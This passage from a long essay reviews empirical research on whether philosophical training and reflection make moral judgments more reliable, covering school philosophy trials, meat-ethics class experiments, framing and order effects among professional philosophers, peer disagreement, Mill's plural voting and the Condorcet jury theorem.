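The foundation then paid for a much larger trial, planned to include 200 schools and 15,000 pupils (Styles, *Philosophy for Children*). Lord, Dirie and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of philosophy for children*, compared 75 schools that received the programme with 123 that did not. They found no evidence that it improved reading or maths, either for all pupils or for poorer pupils eligible for free school meals, the group with the largest gains in both subjects in the earlier trial. The foundation rated the reliability of this result five padlocks out of five.

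The Education Endowment Foundation's current page on the 48-school trial, *Philosophy for Children*, describes it as a test under the best possible conditions, whereas the original report classed it as a test of whether the programme can work at scale. The new label makes the two trials' results easier to reconcile, since a programme may help when experts are closely involved in delivering it and fail when they are not. The Foundation reports that after two years of the larger trial, 35 of the 75 schools were running the programme below the expected level, including six that had never started it. But anyone who wants to teach reflection to a whole population should expect similar problems with delivery.

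Reading and maths scores are a poor measure of skill in reflecting on values. *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021), a report on the larger trial by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, makes this objection in its headline. A girl could become much better at noticing that she judges her friends more gently than strangers, yet read no faster. Likewise, two months' extra progress in reading would not have shown that anyone had learned to reflect.

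The larger trial's closest measure of reflection was a pair of statements in a pupil survey, one about explaining ideas well and the other about working with people who disagree. The programme made no significant difference to the answers. The foundation accepts that single statements may be too crude a measure. Self-ratings could even mislead, because a child who has just discovered how hard it is to explain an idea may rate herself lower than before. Teachers were far more positive, and 96 per cent of those in the programme thought their pupils had come to respect other people's opinions more. But they had run the sessions themselves, and they could not see how the same children would have developed without the programme.

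Some older and smaller studies did test reasoning directly. Six that Gorard and colleagues mention had an average effect of 0.43 of a standard deviation, but they measured different things, and some used a reasoning test written for Lipman's curriculum, which would have given an advantage to pupils who had followed it. A fairer test might be to have pupils judge two cases that fall under one of their own principles, on a subject the class had never discussed, and count how many notice when their judgments conflict.

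The foundation has no plans for another trial. The programme is cheap, at roughly £16 per pupil per year in the 48 schools, and it did no measurable harm to reading or maths. Neither trial shows that it would make pupils' later votes more reflective, though a school might reasonably adopt it for other reasons.

### What philosophy students gain

University students who major in philosophy spend far more time on it than children with one lesson a week. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) analysed survey records from 649,511 American students at 804 colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Philosophy graduates have long done well on entrance tests for graduate and law school, but Prinzing and Vazquez found that people who are already good at such tests are more likely to choose philosophy. A student one standard deviation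 above average on the verbal section of the SAT, a college entrance test, had 57 per cent greater odds of majoring in it.

To allow for this, the researchers compared philosophy majors with other students who had similar college entrance scores. Suppose philosophy majors score 60 points higher than everyone else on a later test, and students with entrance scores like theirs usually score 27 points higher whatever they study. The adjusted difference is then 33 points. Family income, good schooling and verbal ability should already have affected the entrance score, so the researchers don't have to measure each separately.

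After adjustment, philosophy majors averaged 573 out of 800 on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate entrance test, against 540 for other students, a lead of about half a standard deviation. On the LSAT, a law school entrance test mainly of logic, they averaged 157 against 155. They ranked first among 57 majors on both. They did no better than other students on the mathematical section of the GRE, which is some evidence that they were not simply more ambitious or more practised at taking tests.

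Adjusting for an earlier score works only to the extent that the score measures the same abilities as the later test. The SAT has no section on logical reasoning, as Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge, so a student who chooses philosophy may already be better at logic than a classmate with the same SAT score. An entrance score also doesn't measure how fast a student is improving at 18. Someone who argues with her friends every evening might improve faster than her classmates whatever she studied, and might also be more likely to choose philosophy. A randomised trial would deal with both problems, but few students would agree to have their degree subject assigned at random.

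Prinzing and Vazquez also used two questionnaires about habits of mind such as curiosity, rigour and openness to other views. Students had answered the same questions on arrival, so the adjustment for where they started is more direct here. Philosophy majors finished ahead by 0.24 and 0.21 of a standard deviation. But the students rated themselves, and people tend to do so favourably. Philosophy teachers also praise open-mindedness, so four years with them might teach students to claim it more readily.

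The test results are decent evidence that studying philosophy improves some kinds of reasoning, but they do not show that the graduates had revised their values or become better at noticing conflicts among those values. People who argue well can use that skill to defend whatever they already believed. Most people will also not take a philosophy degree, as fewer than one in a hundred of the students in these records did.

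### One class on the ethics of eating meat

Even people with little free time might manage a single class. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested the effect of one class on 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. The students met weekly in small discussion groups led by graduate teaching assistants. For one week, about half of the groups discussed the ethics of eating meat and the rest discussed giving to charity.

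The assignment was only partly random. In the spring, most groups ran in pairs at the same hour, and the researchers gradually raised the enrolment limit in each pair so that students split between the two groups without knowing the topics. They could not repeat this in the autumn. The assistants chose their own topics, and everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian.

Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. About a week later, 43 per cent of them agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of students in the charity groups.

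The three researchers had disagreed about whether the students would also eat differently. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the subject, expected them to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had earlier found that philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more than other professors do but report eating meat about as often. The researchers obtained campus receipts for 495 students. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both the meat groups and the charity groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent for the meat groups and stayed at 52 per cent for the charity groups. The researchers also gave every student a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant. In both the meat and charity groups, only a tenth of those who used the voucher chose a meal without meat, but this is weak evidence because two-thirds of the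 vouchers went unused.

Students' views on whether eating factory-farmed meat is unethical accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how often they bought it, so being convinced by Rachels's argument may not fully explain why some changed their diets. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have felt disgust or guilt, or found that vegetarianism now seemed more normal, without changing their moral view. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students bought meat a little less often.

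The result also varied with the teacher. In one teaching assistant's groups, 27 per cent of students agreed with Rachels's conclusion, about the same as in the charity groups, while in another's 59 per cent agreed. Who leads a discussion should have no bearing on whether eating meat is wrong, so this looks like a failure of independence from irrelevant influences. The failure might be less serious if the difference arose because some assistants explained the arguments better, but the researchers did not record how each assistant taught.

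### The same class with and without the video

The video might have caused most of the effect. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) tested this by repeating the class with 730 students. All of them read and discussed Rachels. About half of the groups began by watching the video, and in the others the assistants tried to keep the discussion fairly unemotional. This time most of the assistants were not vegetarians.

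Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 per cent at the start of term to 54 per cent after the class, enough to pass a motion that needed the support of half the students. The video made no detectable difference to opinion, so reading and talking may have been enough to produce the change. But the researchers did not survey similar students who had missed the class, so they could not rule out other causes during the five or six weeks between the questionnaires.

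The purchases are harder to interpret, because the researchers could obtain receipts for only 113 of the students. Meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of all purchases among those who saw the video and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who did not. It stayed at about 30 per cent among 226 students from outside the courses. The decline among students who did not see the video was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers counted only purchases of at least $4.99. Students with vegetarian and non-vegetarian assistants cut back by similar amounts.

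At the end of each class, the assistant left the room and the students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Of all the students, 39 per cent pledged, but the proportion ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 79 per cent in another. One assistant reported that before she left, a student stood up and announced a pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. Students may have learned from one another's reasons during the discussion, but such an announcement adds no further reason to pledge. A total of such pledges would therefore partly reflect how many people had followed the first to speak.

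### How long the changes last

In *Changing Hearts and Plates*, Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial of something quicker than a class: pamphlets promoting a vegan diet on grounds of animal welfare. They tracked about 200,000 meals on a college campus over two academic years. The pamphlets had no significant long-term effect on the students as a whole. During the semester in which students received them, men ate less poultry and fish and women ate less beef, by about two percentage points in each case, but these effects disappeared after two months. The effects may also have been due to chance, since dividing data by sex, period and type of meat is likely to produce some chance differences.

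In the first Riverside experiment, meat purchases did not appear to recover over several weeks. This is weak evidence that discussion changes people more deeply than a pamphlet does, because the receipts ended in December and the pandemic prevented the researchers from following the later students for a year. In a year-long experiment that Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe, economics students attended about 55 minutes of teaching on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of their purchases, but returned roughly to its old level by the end of the year.

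Receipts are an imperfect measure of whether a student still holds a view. She may still think eating meat is wrong but buy a burger because she is tired and her friends are having one. Another student may keep buying the vegetarian lunch out of habit after she has forgotten why she started.

### Whether the new view is the student's own

The Riverside researchers chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that the typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat. If good reflection moves students, it should therefore move them towards eating less of it. That makes an effect easier to detect but harder to attribute to reflection, because persuasion would move students the same way. The assistants presented arguments on both sides, but the only assigned reading argued against eating meat.

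Researchers could check for the kind of persuasion that worries Carlsmith by giving half of the groups an equally skilful article in defence of eating meat. They could then give each group the other article and see whether the two sets of students reached the same view. Asking the students again a year later, after they had heard the strongest objections to their new view, would fairly test whether they kept it.

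The charity groups' results show why the direction of a change is not enough to judge whether it came from better reflection. These students had read an article by Singer arguing that people should give money to effective charities instead of spending it on luxuries. Afterwards they were less likely than the meat groups to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have resented the challenge to their spending. They may also have understood for the first time how much Singer was asking them to give up, since he counts restaurant meals as luxuries. Resentment would distort their answers, whereas reflection should give them a clearer idea of the sacrifice, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations.

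Teaching the whole public would also require many teachers, and their own judgment would matter if students' conclusions depend on who leads the discussion. More training may not remove bias from that judgment, since the order and framing of questions have influenced even professional philosophers in experiments.

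## Experiments on the moral judgments of professional philosophers

Professional philosophers have the time and training to reflect that most people lack. Universities pay ethicists to think about values, and ethicists have spent years looking for the kind of conflict that 21 of the 100 voters missed. If their answers are stable and largely shared, more time and better teaching might make the public's answers similarly stable and shared. If not, the aggregate might be unreliable even if everyone had a philosopher's education.

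The experiments grew out of a dispute about whether judgments about imaginary cases, which moral philosophers often argue from, are good evidence. From the early 2000s, researchers reported that ordinary people's judgments about such cases vary with cultural background, the order of the cases and even personality. Many philosophers answered with what became known as the expertise defence, which holds that untrained people's mistakes are poor evidence about trained philosophers, just as beginners' mistakes are no reason to doubt a theorem. The defence assumes that training protects people from irrelevant influences. Horvath and Wiegmann point out in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* that researchers can check this fairly easily by giving philosophers the same cases.

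### The trolley and disease cases

In the trolley cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, she can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack off a footbridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet people tend to judge the push more harshly. A third version, Drop, replaces the push with a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor.

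The doctrine of double effect, a traditional explanation of why Push seems worse, holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The bystander uses the hiker to stop the boxcar, whereas the person on the side track plays no part in the rescue. The doctrine treats Drop like Push, because the bystander who opens a trapdoor avoids physical contact but still uses the victim as a means.

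The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the disease case in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under the first, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) recount in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that 72 per cent chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, but only 22 per cent did when they read about deaths.

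### The 2015 experiment

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated the trolley case Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They then chose between programmes in two disaster cases, one worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

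The researchers tried to design the experiment so that any effect of expertise would be likely to appear. They used famous cases that most philosophers would recognise. They also told a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions and wordings of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds after reading a case before they could answer.

Switch was the least stable trolley case. Its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the average judgment went from slightly good to slightly bad. The rating for Push moved only from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned the push seem to have judged Switch more harshly as a result. Among all respondents, 24 per cent gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did when Push came first. For Drop and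 Switch, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent.

The wording of the disaster cases made an even larger difference. In the first case they saw, 79 per cent of the philosophers chose the risky programme if they read about deaths and 32 per cent if they read about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

Philosophers who specialise in ethics appeared no less affected by the order of the cases than other philosophers. Among professors with this specialism, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases alike when Switch came first and 56 per cent did so when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems were no steadier than the rest. Neither were those who said they had held a stable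 opinion beforehand, so people apparently cannot tell whether their own judgments are stable.

The instruction to reflect doubled the median time people took over the first trolley case, from 49 to 98 seconds, and made them less likely to rate the two cases alike (39 per cent with the instruction, 54 per cent without it). But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that it weakened the effects of order or wording.

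The evidence that training does not reduce these effects is stronger for wording than for order. Judging from the figures for specialists and other philosophers, changing the order shifted philosophers as a whole by about 14 points, from roughly 39 per cent to 53, compared with more than 20 points among all respondents. The difference between philosophers and other academics was not quite statistically significant, so training may reduce the order effect somewhat. For wording, the margin of error is consistent with philosophers being a little less affected than others, but not with their being nearly immune.

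### When the order of cases changes a principle

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which cases were presented affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. Besides trolley cases, the experiment used pairs in which the same conduct, such as drunk driving, is harmless in one case and fatal in the other. It also used pairs that contrast causing harm with allowing it. For example, one person snatches a life preserver from someone who is drowning, and another fails to offer his own.

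Afterwards, the researchers asked about general principles. Of the philosophers who had seen the Switch type of case first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen it second. Endorsement did not shift in this way in the other groups. The philosophers seem to have chosen a principle that fitted the judgments they had just made, without noticing that those judgments depended on the order of the cases.

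The method of reflective equilibrium involves adjusting principles to fit judgments about cases. If the order in which a person considers the cases distorts one of her judgments, adjusting her principle to fit it will distort the principle too, and the error will spread to every other case the principle covers. Someone who cared less about consistency would confine the mistake to one case.

However, the effect did not replicate in 2015. 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction. The original gap of 16 points is well outside the margin of error for the 2015 comparison. Unlike the first experiment, the second included the disaster cases and asked half of the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers both took part under conditions close to the original and had not heard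 of the earlier research, which is too few to tell whether the first result was due to chance.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found one new effect on principles. Of the philosophers who had rated Drop, 32 per cent said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming someone impersonally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had rated Push. But this was one of many comparisons, and some would probably be significant by chance.

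### Whether order and wording are irrelevant

A defender of the philosophers could argue that order is relevant. Someone who sees Push first may notice that the person on the side track has as strong a claim not to be killed as the hiker, and so rate Switch more harshly. Someone who sees Switch first may notice this only after submitting her rating of it. The two may then hold the same opinion despite having given different ratings. The question about principles avoids this problem because everyone answered it after seeing both cases, but the result for that question did not replicate.

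This reply works better for novices than for experts. In 2015, 77 per cent of the philosophers said they already knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, so those philosophers are unlikely to have learned much from reading another trolley case. The reply also does not apply to the main wording effect, because the researchers measured it on the first disaster case each person saw.

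Some researchers defend the response to wording too. Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, and "400 people will die" as meaning at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme really is more attractive when the text mentions lives saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same reading should have produced the same gap in the second disaster case. Instead, people's second answers moved towards the answers others gave to the opposite wording, as if the first case had anchored them. People who knew about framing effects would presumably have realised that the numbers were exact, but the wording affected them as much as anyone.

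### What a minute and a half can show

An ethicist may spend a year on an article, present it to hostile colleagues and compare her verdict on one case with her verdicts on dozens of others. Unlike filling in a questionnaire, this work might lead her to revise a first reaction that depended on the order of two cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say their result surprised them, but they still do not expect that the order would change the mind of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic articles on the trolley problem.

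Neither fifteen seconds nor the minute and a half that people typically took is enough time for much reflection, so the experiment cannot rule out that a month of work would remove the effects. But longer work helps only if the philosopher comes across the other order or wording and corrects for it. Most participants had already encountered these cases during their careers, and many knew about framing effects, yet this did not protect them. Other philosophers also influence which arguments the profession accepts, and most of them spend much less time reading an article than its author spent writing it.

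A better test would give each philosopher one of two wordings of an unfamiliar dilemma, pay them to write about it for several weeks, and compare the two groups' conclusions. If the groups agreed, the quick reactions would matter much less. Such a test would also be closer than any questionnaire to the kind of reflection that a reflective preference requires.

### Later experiments

Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing, following a plan they had registered in advance. In one of their cases, Carl sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants said how far they agreed with the statement that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the five swimmers being saved. For others, the statement ended with the fisherman being killed.

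Across the five cases together, framing shifted the judgments of both groups. The shift was somewhat smaller among the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. A version of the disease case produced the largest effect and was the only case that had a clear effect on the philosophers. The wording of the shark case also affected the laypeople but had no clear effect on the philosophers, which Horvath and Wiegmann call a genuine advantage for the philosophers. In reply to a reader, however, they accepted that the effect on the laypeople would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests. Finding a significant effect in only one group is also weak evidence that the groups differ, because similar results can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

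At least one reported bias among philosophers is probably not real. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, lists an experiment about a man who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. In it, 36 per cent of philosophers said the man was obliged to shoot when the text called him "you", but only 9 per cent did when it called him "Jim". Horvath and Wiegmann looked for this kind of effect in a larger study and found none in either group of participants.

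Further experiments reportedly confirm that the order in which cases are presented affects moral philosophers' judgments, and find that irrelevant extra options do too. The effect of extra options matters for aggregation. If a philosopher's preference between two policies depends on whether the list includes a third that she would never choose, she has no fixed ranking for a voting rule to use.

### How many judgments would change

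Demaree-Cotton argues that these effects leave most moral judgments unchanged. If 24 per cent of people give an answer when the cases come in one order and 45 per cent give it when they come in the other, she infers that 21 people in 100 would have answered differently had the order changed and 79 would have answered the same. Across the studies she collected, the share who would have answered the same averages about 80 per cent, which she thinks is high enough to trust moral judgments provisionally. She also expects everyday moral convictions to be more stable than judgments about runaway trolleys, because framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes.

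McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups does not show how likely an individual is to change. The gap of 21 points is only the minimum share of people who would change their answer. Out of every 100 people, the same gap would appear if 21 moved one way and nobody moved back, or if 45 moved one way and 24 the other, for a total of 69 changed answers. Researchers would have to give the same people both versions to learn the true number, far enough apart that people did not simply repeat their first answer.

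McDonald and colleagues combined 109 articles on positive and negative wordings of moral questions. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after they allowed for journals' tendency to publish striking results. By the same measure, the effect on philosophers in the first disaster case was about 1.1, so that case is an extreme example. Demaree-Cotton leaves cases like it out of her average because they ask people to choose a programme rather than judge it morally. The wording of a typical moral question would probably affect philosophers much less.

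When a group votes, though, even a modest effect can change the winner. A panel of the 2015 philosophers would have adopted the risky programme by 79 votes to 21 if the ballot mentioned deaths, and rejected it by 68 to 32 if the ballot mentioned lives saved. Adding members would not help, since they would all read the same ballot. Printing half of the ballots each way would give the risky programme about 55 per cent. That result would be highly repeatable, and nobody could choose the winner by choosing the wording. But it would only average two reactions, and would not show what the philosophers would think after comparing the wordings. It would be better to show everyone both wordings, explain that they describe the same outcomes, and ask them to decide again.

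### Where philosophers agree

Philosophers could also give stable answers and still disagree with one another. For *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in 2020, and 1,785 completed it. The table shows the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each view. Respondents could choose more than one theory of ethics, and those not counted in the table gave other answers.

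| Question | Most common answer | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of ethics | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |
| Nature of morality | Moral realism, 62% | Moral anti-realism, 26% |
| Divert the trolley to save five? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
| Push a man off a bridge to save five? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible, 48% | Only animal products permissible, 27%; neither, 18% |
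| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, deontologists by duties that sometimes forbid the act with the best results, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do. Philosophers are divided almost evenly among these theories, with 25 per cent choosing only virtue ethics, 21 per cent only consequentialism and 20 per cent only deontology.

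Professional philosophers agree much more about abortion and capital punishment than about moral theory. This is encouraging for aggregation, because a group can choose a policy without agreeing on why it is right. But the agreement may come from a shared background. Most of the respondents work in the United States or Britain, about four in five are men, and more favour socialism (53 per cent) than capitalism (30 per cent). A group that resembled the public in these respects might reflect just as carefully and agree on something else.

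Bourget and Chalmers had asked 30 of the same questions in 2009. In comparable departments, no position, including the two on the nature of morality, gained or lost more than 7.5 points over the eleven years. Among people who answered both surveys, most net changes were under two points. Bourget and Chalmers take this as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views, although changes in opposite directions would cancel out in these figures. Both surveys worded these questions identically, so the profession's answers could be stable over a decade even if different wording would change many of them.

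### Why the disagreement lasts

Consequentialists and deontologists may disagree because there is no fact of the matter, in which case, like Oona and her counterpart, they have reached different views without either making a mistake. But disagreement alone is weak evidence for this. The same philosophers split 42 per cent to 41 on whether time travel is metaphysically possible, and few people would conclude from the vote that the question has no answer.

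Philosophers may disagree because the questions are hard. Ethics has no experiments to settle disputes between theories, and a long argument can fail at any step. Eleven years without convergence would then be unsurprising, since some problems in mathematics stayed open for centuries. Philosophers might also agree more about abortion than about theory because the practical question is easier, though a shared culture would produce the same pattern. If this explanation is right, the majority view among careful people is some evidence of the truth, as long as each person tends to do better than chance and they have not all copied one another.

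The judges may instead be unreliable. The experiments support this more directly than the survey does, but the kind of unreliability they show does not explain the lasting disagreement in the survey. A person whose judgments depend on order and wording should waver rather than remain a consequentialist from 2009 to 2020. Lasting disagreement would need lasting causes, such as a philosopher's temperament, upbringing or the views of her professors. Such causes are plausible, and if most philosophers share them, consulting more philosophers will only repeat the bias.

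Each of these explanations could be true of different questions. Most careful people might be able to find the answer to whether the state may execute murderers, while there may be no fact about exactly how much suffering outweighs a broken promise. Surveying philosophers cannot show which explanation applies to which question, because those who disagree about ethics also disagree about that.

### Whether equals should move towards each other

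A philosopher who doesn't know why her colleagues disagree with her still has to decide how confident to remain. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, call two people peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

Suppose two cancer doctors, Mira and Paul, read the same scan. Mira thinks the patient has less than six months to live, and Paul thinks he has more. Each has been right in 80 per cent of past cases, and their errors are unrelated. Before she hears from Paul, Mira should be 80 per cent confident. Once they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that Mira would be right and Paul wrong was 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and the reverse was equally likely, so her confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If Paul were right only 60 per cent of the time, the two chances would be 0.32 and 0.12, and Mira could remain about 73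 per cent confident.

Conciliationists think this holds for peer disagreement in general. Each peer should move towards the other's view, because from a neutral standpoint neither is more likely to have made the mistake. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that the neutral standpoint leaves out the evidence itself. If Mira has read the scan correctly and Paul has overlooked a shadow, the scan supports her conclusion, and it would be odd for his mistake to cancel her good reasoning.

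Conciliationists answer that Paul could say the same thing just as sincerely. If Mira may use her own reading of the scan to show that Paul went wrong, she can dismiss anyone who disagrees with her. But many able philosophers reject conciliationism, so by their own standard its defenders should apparently become less confident in it.

In the 2020 survey, 70 per cent of philosophers said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19 per cent denied it. A philosopher who accepts this can regard a colleague's opposing view as reasonable without giving up her own. But that does not settle how confident she should be. Even if Mira and Paul both responded reasonably to the scan, the patient will either live for six months or not, and Mira has still learned that someone with a record as good as hers thinks she is wrong.

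### How to recognise an equal

Mira and Paul can compare their records because patients eventually die or survive, but moral judgments have no such record. Ana would ban assisted dying, and Cleo would allow it for anyone who suffers unbearably. They probably also disagree about whether killing is worse than letting die, whether a person can consent to her own death, and how far to trust religious tradition. Suppose they compare their views on 20 related questions and differ on 15. As far as Ana can tell, Cleo got all 15 wrong, so Ana has no reason to consider her an equal, and Cleo draws the same conclusion about Ana.

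The philosopher Adam Elga, who thinks that people should give their peers' opinions as much weight as their own, made this point about abortion. Opponents on such questions seldom count each other as peers, so his view does not require them to abandon their convictions. But each dismisses the other by relying on opinions that the other disputes. If Ana set aside everything she and Cleo disagree about, she could judge Cleo only by the five remaining questions. Both could be right about those and still differ greatly in how well they judge the rest.

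Ana and Cleo could use more neutral tests, checking each other's knowledge of the facts, their logic, and whether their answers change with the wording of a question. Studying philosophy appears to improve some of these skills, though the experiments suggest that it does little to make people's answers less sensitive to wording. Such tests would identify careless reasoners, but would not show which of two careful reasoners has the better starting points.

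Philosophers also disagree about what counts as good reasoning in ethics. In the 2015 experiment, people rated Push worse than Drop (5.3 against 4.5 on average), although the two differ mainly in whether the killer touches the victim. A consequentialist can take this as a sign that the reluctance to push is a reflex that a good judge would overcome. A deontologist can reply that people still rated Drop worse than Switch (3.7), as the doctrine of double effect implies, and that a judge who felt no reluctance would be missing something. If the two graded the same exam in moral reasoning, their views on trolley cases would determine whom each passed.

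## Extra votes or a special role for trained people

Examiners who disagree about consequentialism may never agree on who should pass a test of moral reasoning. A society could still give trained people more influence by relying on cruder signs of competence, or by giving them a narrower role than ruling. John Stuart Mill took the first approach in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), proposing that educated people have more votes than others. A much newer proposal would leave voting unchanged and have ethicists and policymakers screen the public's moral attitudes before those attitudes influence policy.

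### Plural voting

Mill thought good government required nearly everyone to have a vote. But most voters would then be manual labourers, and he feared they would understand too little about politics and make laws to suit their own class. So he wanted some people to have several votes.

His argument begins with two people who have a joint interest in some business and disagree about it. One of them has to give way, and he thinks it is worse if the wiser one does. With voting, neither has to give way completely, because every opinion counts for something and the better opinion can count for more. He thinks people rightly resent having no say, but only a fool would resent giving more say to someone who understands the matter better. The argument applies only to shared concerns. When a decision affects only one person, she may follow her own opinion, however much wiser her neighbour is.

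Mill admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought a rough ranking of large groups was possible. He would have preferred to test people's education directly through a national examination, but without a trustworthy one he proposed using occupation. He ranked employers above labourers, foremen and skilled workers above the unskilled, and bankers, merchants and manufacturers above tradesmen. Two or more votes might go to anyone who had done one of the superior jobs for about three years, to university graduates, and to members of professions with serious entry requirements. He refused to base the extra votes on wealth, because he thought rising in the world depended far more on luck than on merit.

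He also set two limits. The people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else, and anyone, however poor, must be able to earn the same votes by passing a voluntary exam. He named no maximum number of votes, but the first limit implies one. If 100 people in an electorate of 1,000 qualify, each can have eight votes, because their 800 votes are fewer than the other 900. If 300 people qualify, each can have only two. Once half the electorate qualifies, nobody can have extra votes.

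Mill's tests are poor evidence of reflection. He thought that both virtue and intelligence made a person's judgment worth more, but none of his tests measures virtue or shows whether someone has thought carefully about her values. A banker has shown that he can manage complicated interests, but he also has those interests to protect. If he gets three votes on a bill about debt, they give extra weight to his stake in the result as well as to his skill.

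With better evidence, extra votes could make up for a shortage of time. Suppose a representative 20 of the 100 voters in the earlier example have reflected, and only they get extra votes. If they have two votes each, the vote is tied at 60. If they have three each, Y wins by 74 to 66, and the 20 still have fewer votes in total than the other 80. Y would also win if everyone had reflected. But if 20 people who favoured Y all along get three votes each instead, Y wins by 80 to 60 whether or not reflection would have changed anyone's mind.

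### The jury theorem

How many votes a wiser person should have is partly a mathematical question. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the basic result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, and it rests on these assumptions:

- One of the options is correct.
- Each voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and p is greater than one half.
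- The voters' chances of being right are independent, so learning that one voter is right tells us nothing about the others.

If N voters, where N is odd, are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h) for every h from (N + 1)/2 to N. C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N, and the sum adds up the chances of every result in which more than half are right. Condorcet showed that if p is above one half, this probability rises towards certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time with three voters, 75 per cent with 11 and 98 per cent with 101. When each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, larger groups do worse, and the majority of 101 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time.

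Equal votes are not generally the best rule when some voters are more competent than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best rule for independent voters choosing between two options that are equally likely to be correct beforehand. Each voter gets a weight proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right, and the option with more total weight wins. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the voter's odds of being right, which are 9 to 1 when p is 0.9 and 1.5 to 1 when p is 0.6. When independent voters agree, their odds multiply, and logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the group can add up weights as it would add up votes.

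| Probability of being right | Best weight, if a voter at 0.6 has one vote |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 |

Suppose a group has three members, an expert who is right with probability 0.9 and two others who are each right with probability 0.6. Under simple majority, the group is right if the expert is right and at least one of the others agrees (0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756), or if the expert is wrong and both of the others are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036), for a total of 79.2 per cent. The best weights give the expert 5.4 votes and the others one each, so she always decides the outcome and the group is right 90 per cent of the time. Even when both of the others disagree with her, she is four times as likely to be right as they are.

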